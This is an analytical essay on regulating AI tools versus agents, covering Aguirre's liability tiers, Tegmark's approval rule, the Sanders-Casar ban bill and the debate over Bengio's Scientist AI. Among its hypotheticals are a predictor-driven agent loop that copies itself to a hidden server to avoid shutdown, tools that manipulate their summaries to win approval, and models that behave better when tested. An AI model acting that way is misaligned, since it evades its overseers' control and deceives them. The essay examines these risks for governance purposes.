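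A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system qualifies for a safe harbour. One safe harbour covers weak systems, which perform worse than a human expert at their intended tasks. Another covers narrow systems, which have a fixed and limited range of tasks. A third covers passive systems, which can do very little without direct human involvement "even under modest modification". A fourth covers systems that their developers can guarantee are safe and controllable.

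The remaining safe harbour, for models that use little computation, has the same weakness as the caps. Aguirre would set its threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so a model could use up to 10^26 FLOP in training. By Kaplan's figures, most of the 2026 Claude models might fall within that limit, and a developer needs only credible estimates of training computation and running speed to claim the exemption. Unless regulators set the threshold much lower, some of the most capable agents in the world could be exempt from the liability that Aguirre designed for them.

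Strict liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Aguirre therefore wants judges to be able to halt dangerous projects, and he wants a licensing system to eventually take over from liability. Licences would depend on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is below a stated level.

| Tier | Which systems | Example | Before training | Before release |
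|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Siri, presumably | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | AlphaFold, GPT-4 | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | o3 | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | A 2026 agent that works alone for hours | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees limited risk, controllability and a permanent off-switch, among other things |
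| 4 | Above either cap | | Banned unless an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned on the same terms |

Aguirre gives examples for each property, and most of the placements in the table follow from them. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, because it matches experts at a single task. GPT-4 is strong only in generality. Aguirre lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 under intelligence, and it is at least as general as GPT-4, so it belongs in tier 2. It would move to tier 3 if users could easily make it carry out long tasks by itself, since Aguirre's test for autonomy covers what a system "can easily be made to perform".

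Aguirre's lists do not make clear which tier self-driving cars belong in. He counts them as autonomous and narrow, which suggests tier 1. But he defines strong intelligence as expert-level performance at whatever a system does best, so a car that drives as well as an expert would be in tier 2.

The licensing system bans only models that exceed the caps, so a company could legally build and sell AGI below them if regulators accepted its safety case. If the caps stopped working, the main barrier to AGI would be the difficulty of making that case. Tegmark's proposal relies on the same barrier from the start.

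### Tegmark's approval rule

Tegmark compares AI with medicines, where a company has to provide evidence that a new drug is safe and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. In *The Hopium Wars*, he proposes that before releasing a system, AI companies should likewise have to show with numbers that they can control it. Better algorithms would not weaken this rule, because it depends on what a system can do, not on how much computation went into it. However, a system that nobody can control might do harm inside the company before anyone applies to release it. Aguirre would require approval before a tier 3 system is trained, and he warns that once a system exists, people will be under enormous pressure to use it and others may steal it.

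Tegmark argues that the United States and China each have a reason to adopt the rule without waiting for the other, because neither government wants its own companies to build something it cannot control. Aguirre makes a similar point about armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which militaries could probably have developed but chose not to. He admits that efforts to stop major powers from getting a technology they strongly want have a poor record.

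So the argument works only on a government that already believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable. US President Donald Trump does not seem to believe this. In September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Holding back also protects a country only from its own AI, not its rival's, so Aguirre wants an agreement that each side can verify.

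A common objection to Tegmark's approach is that it makes tool AI safe by definition. If "tool" just means AI that people can control, almost everyone agrees that society should build tools, and the advice doesn't help anyone work out how to build them. But the approach still has a purpose as a legal rule. Drug law also permits only products that meet its standard, and it changes what companies do because they have to produce evidence that their products meet it.

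Many drugs pass their trials, but nobody knows whether a powerful general AI system could. An AI model might also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Aguirre wants developers to estimate failure rates and hopes that mathematical proofs will back up those estimates, but for now such proofs work only for quite short programs and simple properties. LawZero's safety theorem has the right form, but neither of its factors has been measured, so Scientist AI could not pass Tegmark's test today.

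The objection therefore weakens the claim that tools can do almost everything people want from AI more than it weakens Tegmark's rule. If no general system can pass, the rule amounts to a ban on general AI above some level of ability, and people would have to get the benefits from narrower systems like AlphaFold. Some supporters would accept that, but the claim would be much harder to defend. Aguirre's answer to whether society can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe", and he is optimistic only about systems roughly as powerful as the best of early 2025.

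### Public money and a bill in Congress

Governments have so far done more to fund research on safer AI than to pass laws against AGI. On 16 September 2026, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for its work. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a partnership on Canadian computing power (Soltys, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026). The two countries had already named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation in a joint declaration (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The funding does not require either government to restrict other AI developers.

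A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently ban systems that outperform humans in most domains and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. An earlier outline of the bill used the wording "match or exceed", which would have covered AGI too.

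The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department is fully staffed and has issued rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell these systems. Aguirre would only require developers to report systems of that size.

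The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason counts six of these, including the ability to hack into computers and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call reported that others are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

The bill would ban a system for having a single trait, whereas Aguirre reserves his strictest licence for systems that are strong in all three of his properties. The bill could therefore ban some systems that he and Bengio count as tools. For example, a narrow program that designs proteins has no autonomy, but it might help someone make a biological weapon. Aguirre would put a system with expert knowledge of viruses in a higher tier but would not automatically ban it. Even Scientist AI might be illegal if it worked well,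 because Bengio wants it to help researchers build more advanced AI.

On the other hand, the traits would still apply if better algorithms made 10^25 operations irrelevant. They also resemble a shorter list in Aguirre's essay, where he writes that it would be wise to forbid AI that can improve itself autonomously or is deliberately deceptive. But the bill's wording may cover products people already use. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the bill's sponsors themselves described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs. The bill would let scientists pursue those breakthroughs with AlphaFold, but perhaps not with the general models that many of them use.

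Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some people who want stronger regulation think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country alone.

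In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones, and said that some Republicans might support it. The bill's target would be closer to what Aguirre wants to prohibit. Its drafters would have to decide how much of a company's research AI may do before that research counts as self-improvement. The September bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

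## Would tools lose to agents, or be turned into them?

Laws that favour tools disadvantage anyone who would rather have an agent. Karnofsky's critics expected many people to want agents, because agents would be faster and eventually more intelligent. They also argued that a system that recommends actions can be nearly as dangerous as one that takes them. Bengio's group also worries that a short program can turn a good predictor into an agent.

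### Choosing from a list of plans

Karnofsky's 2012 proposal depended on a person looking at the tool's suggestion before acting on it. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagined asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. In the hopeful version, the tool lists the plan an agent would have carried out, killing everyone, along with a plan to cure all diseases, and people pick the cure.

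Armstrong thought the real list would be much longer. It might contain many ways of killing or lobotomising everyone before the first cure, if it contained one at all. People would still learn from the list, and could use it to correct the tool's model of what they wanted. But a real plan would consist of steps like funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, so people would need the tool's summary to know where the steps led. If designers scored summaries by whether people later agreed with them, the summary of a plan that rewired people's minds to agree would score well.

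In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) raised a related objection, that a tool must already rank outcomes to recommend a plan. It has to work out what the user wants, predict what each plan would lead to, find good plans without trying every possible one, and explain the one it picks. Its builders would therefore face most of the same problems as the builders of a safe agent.

Even explaining a tool's recommendation can be hard. A driver can compare a suggested route with the map, but when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, the full reason was a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. Yudkowsky also imagined a tool that proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein. Nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted.

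The protein example is less worrying than the chess one, because biologists could make the protein and test it before giving it to a patient. Nobody could run a trial of a plan to reorganise the world economy. People can safely use a tool whose suggestions they can't understand if they can test those suggestions on a small scale first, but testing takes time.

Part of the objection also depends on how the tool scores its answers. Suppose plan X has a 90% chance of working if someone carries it out, but only 20% of users would accept it after an honest description. Plan Y has a 50% chance of working, and everyone would accept it. A tool that scores plans by how likely they are to work if carried out ranks X first. A tool that scores its messages by what happens after someone reads them gives X 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and Y 0.5. This second tool could raise X's score by describing the plan less honestly.

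A commenter on Armstrong's post drew roughly this distinction in 2012. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler likewise argues that a system can optimise its advice without optimising it for acceptance. This answers Armstrong's claim that a tool would offer only plans so seductive that nobody would stop them before it was too late. The claim is true of a tool that scores its messages, but a tool that scores plans would not improve their scores by hiding the ones people would reject. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

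If Scientist AI worked as intended, it would make summaries less important too, because a user could ask it directly how likely the plan is to cause a death. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a guardrail should also consider several plausible readings of a safety rule and block any action that would probably break at least one of them.

But someone still has to think of the harm. Armstrong warned that if designers forgot to include human autonomy in their definition of a good summary, the tool's plans would sacrifice it. A list of harms that leaves out autonomy has the same gap. Bengio's group also accepts that asking Scientist AI for plans could bring back dangerous subgoals, even though nobody rewards it for success. Picking the plans most likely to succeed is much like maximising a reward, and if a goal is hard to reach safely, the chosen plan may exploit a loophole in the safety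 rules.

### Waiting for a person

Karnofsky expected most AI to make suggestions because most software did. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without the user's approval, and that people notice the programs that need their input and forget about the rest. For example, a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions), Gwern uses Amdahl's law to explain why the unsupervised share should grow. Under this rule from computing, speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast.

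Suppose an AI works for 60 minutes and a person then takes 10 minutes to approve the result. Removing the person would save a seventh of the time. If the AI becomes 60 times faster, the job takes 11 minutes with the person and one minute without. The faster the AI gets, the larger the share of time its owner saves by dropping the approval step.

People may also stop adding anything to what the tool can do alone. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which humans play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

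There is now some evidence from ordinary work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public AI models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a success rate of 50%. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. If such a task had 200 steps and a person spent five minutes approving each one, the approvals alone would take almost 17 hours. Letting the model work and checking the result at the end makes far more sense.

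This supports Gwern's claim about the market, though METR's measure does not compare agents with people who use the same model as an adviser. A model that fails half the time also needs a person or a reliable test to check its work, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers are easiest to check. METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so supporters of tools would be unwise to count on the difference between the two kinds of task lasting.

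Drexler answers that speed matters much less for the decisions where control matters most. A president or chief executive with superb AI advice could quickly choose from a list of excellent options, or approve a strategy in advance that leaves room for emergencies. Leaders also like to keep their authority. Drexler accepts that tactical decisions may need superhuman speed.

That seems right about who will formally be in charge, but leaders can keep the right to decide and still approve whatever the system suggests. Gwern thought this was already happening in the US drone programme, which was struggling to hire and keep enough human pilots.

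Aguirre would use strict liability to change which choice is profitable. Suppose removing human approval saves a company $1 million a year but adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident costing $1 billion. Under strict liability, the added risk costs the company $1 million a year on average, which cancels the saving. Aguirre hopes most companies would respond by not building AGI until they can make it controllable. He also expects limits on computation to favor systems made of smaller parts that people can monitor, though these may take more engineering effort than one huge model.

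Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster can slow the adoption of agents but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The new advocates largely agree, and do not expect tools to win in an unregulated market. As part of his case against AGI, Aguirre argues that competition pushes people to hand over decisions to AI, and Bengio's group wrote in 2025 that competition between companies and countries is selecting for more autonomous AI. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope that safer ways to get AI's benefits would make agreement easier.

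### Learning by choosing

Gwern's second, more fundamental argument is that even if all anyone wants is good answers, an agent should give better ones, because learning and thinking both involve choices. A system can choose which part of a question to concentrate on, how long to work on it, which examples to study and what new data to collect. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

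Choosing what to observe can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and a researcher wants to know the melting point to within one degree. Heating a sample to each whole degree takes about 1,000 tests. Starting at 500 and halving the remaining range each time takes ten.

Most of the choices on Gwern's list, however, concern only what happens inside the computer. Language models already select which words in a passage to attend to, and this doesn't give them goals for the outside world. Bengio's group objects to training that rewards a model for its effects on the world, but the group's design doesn't prevent a network from allocating its own computing time.

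Collecting new data is the difficult case, and Bengio's group proposes to handle it by estimating each experiment's information gain, which is how much the result is expected to narrow down the competing theories. Scientist AI learns to make this estimate by repeatedly generating a possible experiment, picking one of its theories and predicting the result if that theory were true. A second network then learns to propose experiments, favouring those with a higher gain, and people carry them out.

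Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% under the second. Its expected information gain is about 0.53 bits, where one bit would settle which theory is right. Another experiment would give a positive result 60% of the time under one theory and 50% under the other, for a gain of about 0.007 bits. Scientist AI could recommend the first experiment without having any goal that the result would serve.

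This is a good answer to the claim that only an agent can choose data well. It also includes some of what Gwern argues for, because the network that proposes experiments makes choices and learns from a score. That score comes from Scientist AI's own predictions, not from laboratory results. Bengio and colleagues would still screen the proposals, since an informative experiment can be dangerous, and would exclude any that tamper with the source of the data.

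The remaining disadvantage is speed. Finding the melting point takes ten rounds, and in each round the system has to wait for a person to heat a sample. An agent running a robotic laboratory might finish overnight.

Drexler describes a compromise in which systems act but do not learn on their own. For example, self-driving cars send their driving data to a central team, which trains better software and tests it before sending it back. A thousand cars can gather experience a thousand times faster than one, and no car has to experiment or rewrite its own software.

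AlphaGo is harder for Bengio to explain. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games, which Gwern notes made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman through reinforcement learning, by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had reached. This doesn't weaken Aguirre's case, because he counts AlphaGo as a tool on the grounds that it is narrow and easy to control, however it learned.

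The two positions disagree in the same way about the mathematical proofs of 2026. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced that OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core algorithm for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size.

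These results are good news for anyone who wants AI's benefits without letting it act in the world. Mathematicians can use a proof without trusting the system that found it, since a simple program can check every step. That removes Yudkowsky's worry about plans nobody can check, at least in mathematics. In 2012 he mentioned theorem provers as a rare case in which people guided the AI by suggesting a route to the proof, but provers no longer always need that guidance.

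The proofs are much weaker evidence for Scientist AI. They came from companies that use rewards to train their models, and mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a proof checker can score millions of attempts safely and with little computation. We can't tell from a finished proof how much its discovery owed to those rewards or to a long search through failed attempts. A model trained Bengio's way would have to find comparable proofs to show that prediction is enough.

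### A predictor in a loop

Someone who has a good predictor and wants an agent could write a program that repeats four steps:

1. Describe the goal and everything that has happened so far.
2. Ask how likely each possible next action is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the description and start again.

A language model could suggest possible actions. The predictor needs no memory, because the program keeps the record. Bengio's group warned about this kind of loop in 2025 and said someone might build one by accident.

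Such an agent could be dangerous even if the predictor is perfectly honest. Suppose the goal is to keep a website running for a year. The predictor estimates a 95% chance of success if the program stays where its operators can switch it off, and 97% if the program first copies itself to a server they don't know about. The program makes the copy because that option has the higher estimate. The predictor's estimates are honest and it has no goal of surviving, but the loop has still produced the self-preservation that Bengio designed the predictor to avoid.

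A guardrail would stop this if its list of harms covered unauthorised copying and nobody had removed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2026 that developers put any agency a system needs into readable code behind such a guardrail. This improves on a goal hidden in a neural network, because an inspector can find out what the system is trying to do. But readable code doesn't make the system's behaviour obvious. For example, the four steps above are easy to read, but copying isn't listed in any of them.

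The 2026 safety argument explicitly excludes agents built on the Predictor, so a developer could not use the theorem to show that such an agent is safe. It also excludes deliberate misuse and interactions between several Predictors. The 2025 paper says that technology alone cannot prevent misuse or conversion into an agent, and calls for laws and treaties as well.

In Drexler's model, many AI services together provide the equivalent of general intelligence. Each has a bounded task, a time limit and a fixed budget, and some build new services. A translation system may know a great deal about the world and still only translate. For cancer research, separate systems could model cells, design experiments and compare proposals, while doctors and regulators kept the oversight the law already requires.

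Bounded tasks give a system less reason to seek power, since a translation system with ten seconds to finish a sentence gains nothing by acquiring more computers. But Drexler concedes that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent, that no clear line separates agents from other systems, and that a group of connected services might behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler thinks that people who deliberately build systems to make as much money as possible are an especially difficult problem.

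### Would Scientist AI count as passive?

Scientist AI only reports probabilities, but it may not qualify for the exemption for passive systems in Aguirre's liability rules. To qualify, a system has to stay passive "even under modest modification", and turning Scientist AI into an agent with a four-step loop seems like a modest change.

The developer could reply that the loop is a separate product and that nobody has modified Scientist AI. A court might accept this if customers could reach the system only through the developer's servers, where the guardrail checks every answer and staff can watch for long series of questions about what to do next. The court would find it much harder to accept if anyone could download the model. Aguirre says regulators should assume that people will remove any guardrail they can from a widely available model, and he makes no exception for open models.

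Even when the model stays on the developer's servers, the case for exempting the service is stronger than the case for exempting the model itself. The developer, or anyone who stole the model, could turn it into an agent in an afternoon by adding the loop. The problem gets worse as Scientist AI improves, because more accurate predictions make the resulting agent more capable. Aguirre concedes this difficulty for general, capable systems.

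He suggests that developers could deliberately weaken a system's ability to plan, or build oracles that avoid questions about actions. Neither remedy suits Scientist AI, because its first planned use is as a guardrail, which has to answer questions like "How likely is this action to cause harm?" The loop needs an answer to "How likely is this action to achieve my goal?", and a system that can answer the first question can generally answer the second. Developers could make the system refuse questions about particular goals, such as building a weapon, but they can't remove its ability to predict what actions lead to without also removing the guardrail.

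Read strictly, Aguirre's proposed law would probably deny a powerful, general Scientist AI the exemption for passive systems. It could put the system in the same licensing tier as AGI, because his test for autonomy counts what people can easily make a system do. The exemption for systems with guaranteed safety wouldn't help yet either, since LawZero's safety argument doesn't cover the loop.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general Scientist AI to train specialised ones that each cover a single field of science. Running a model limited to battery materials in a loop would produce an agent that is good at battery research and little else, so the specialised model could qualify for Aguirre's exemption for narrow systems. The general model that trained it would still need a licence and very good security.
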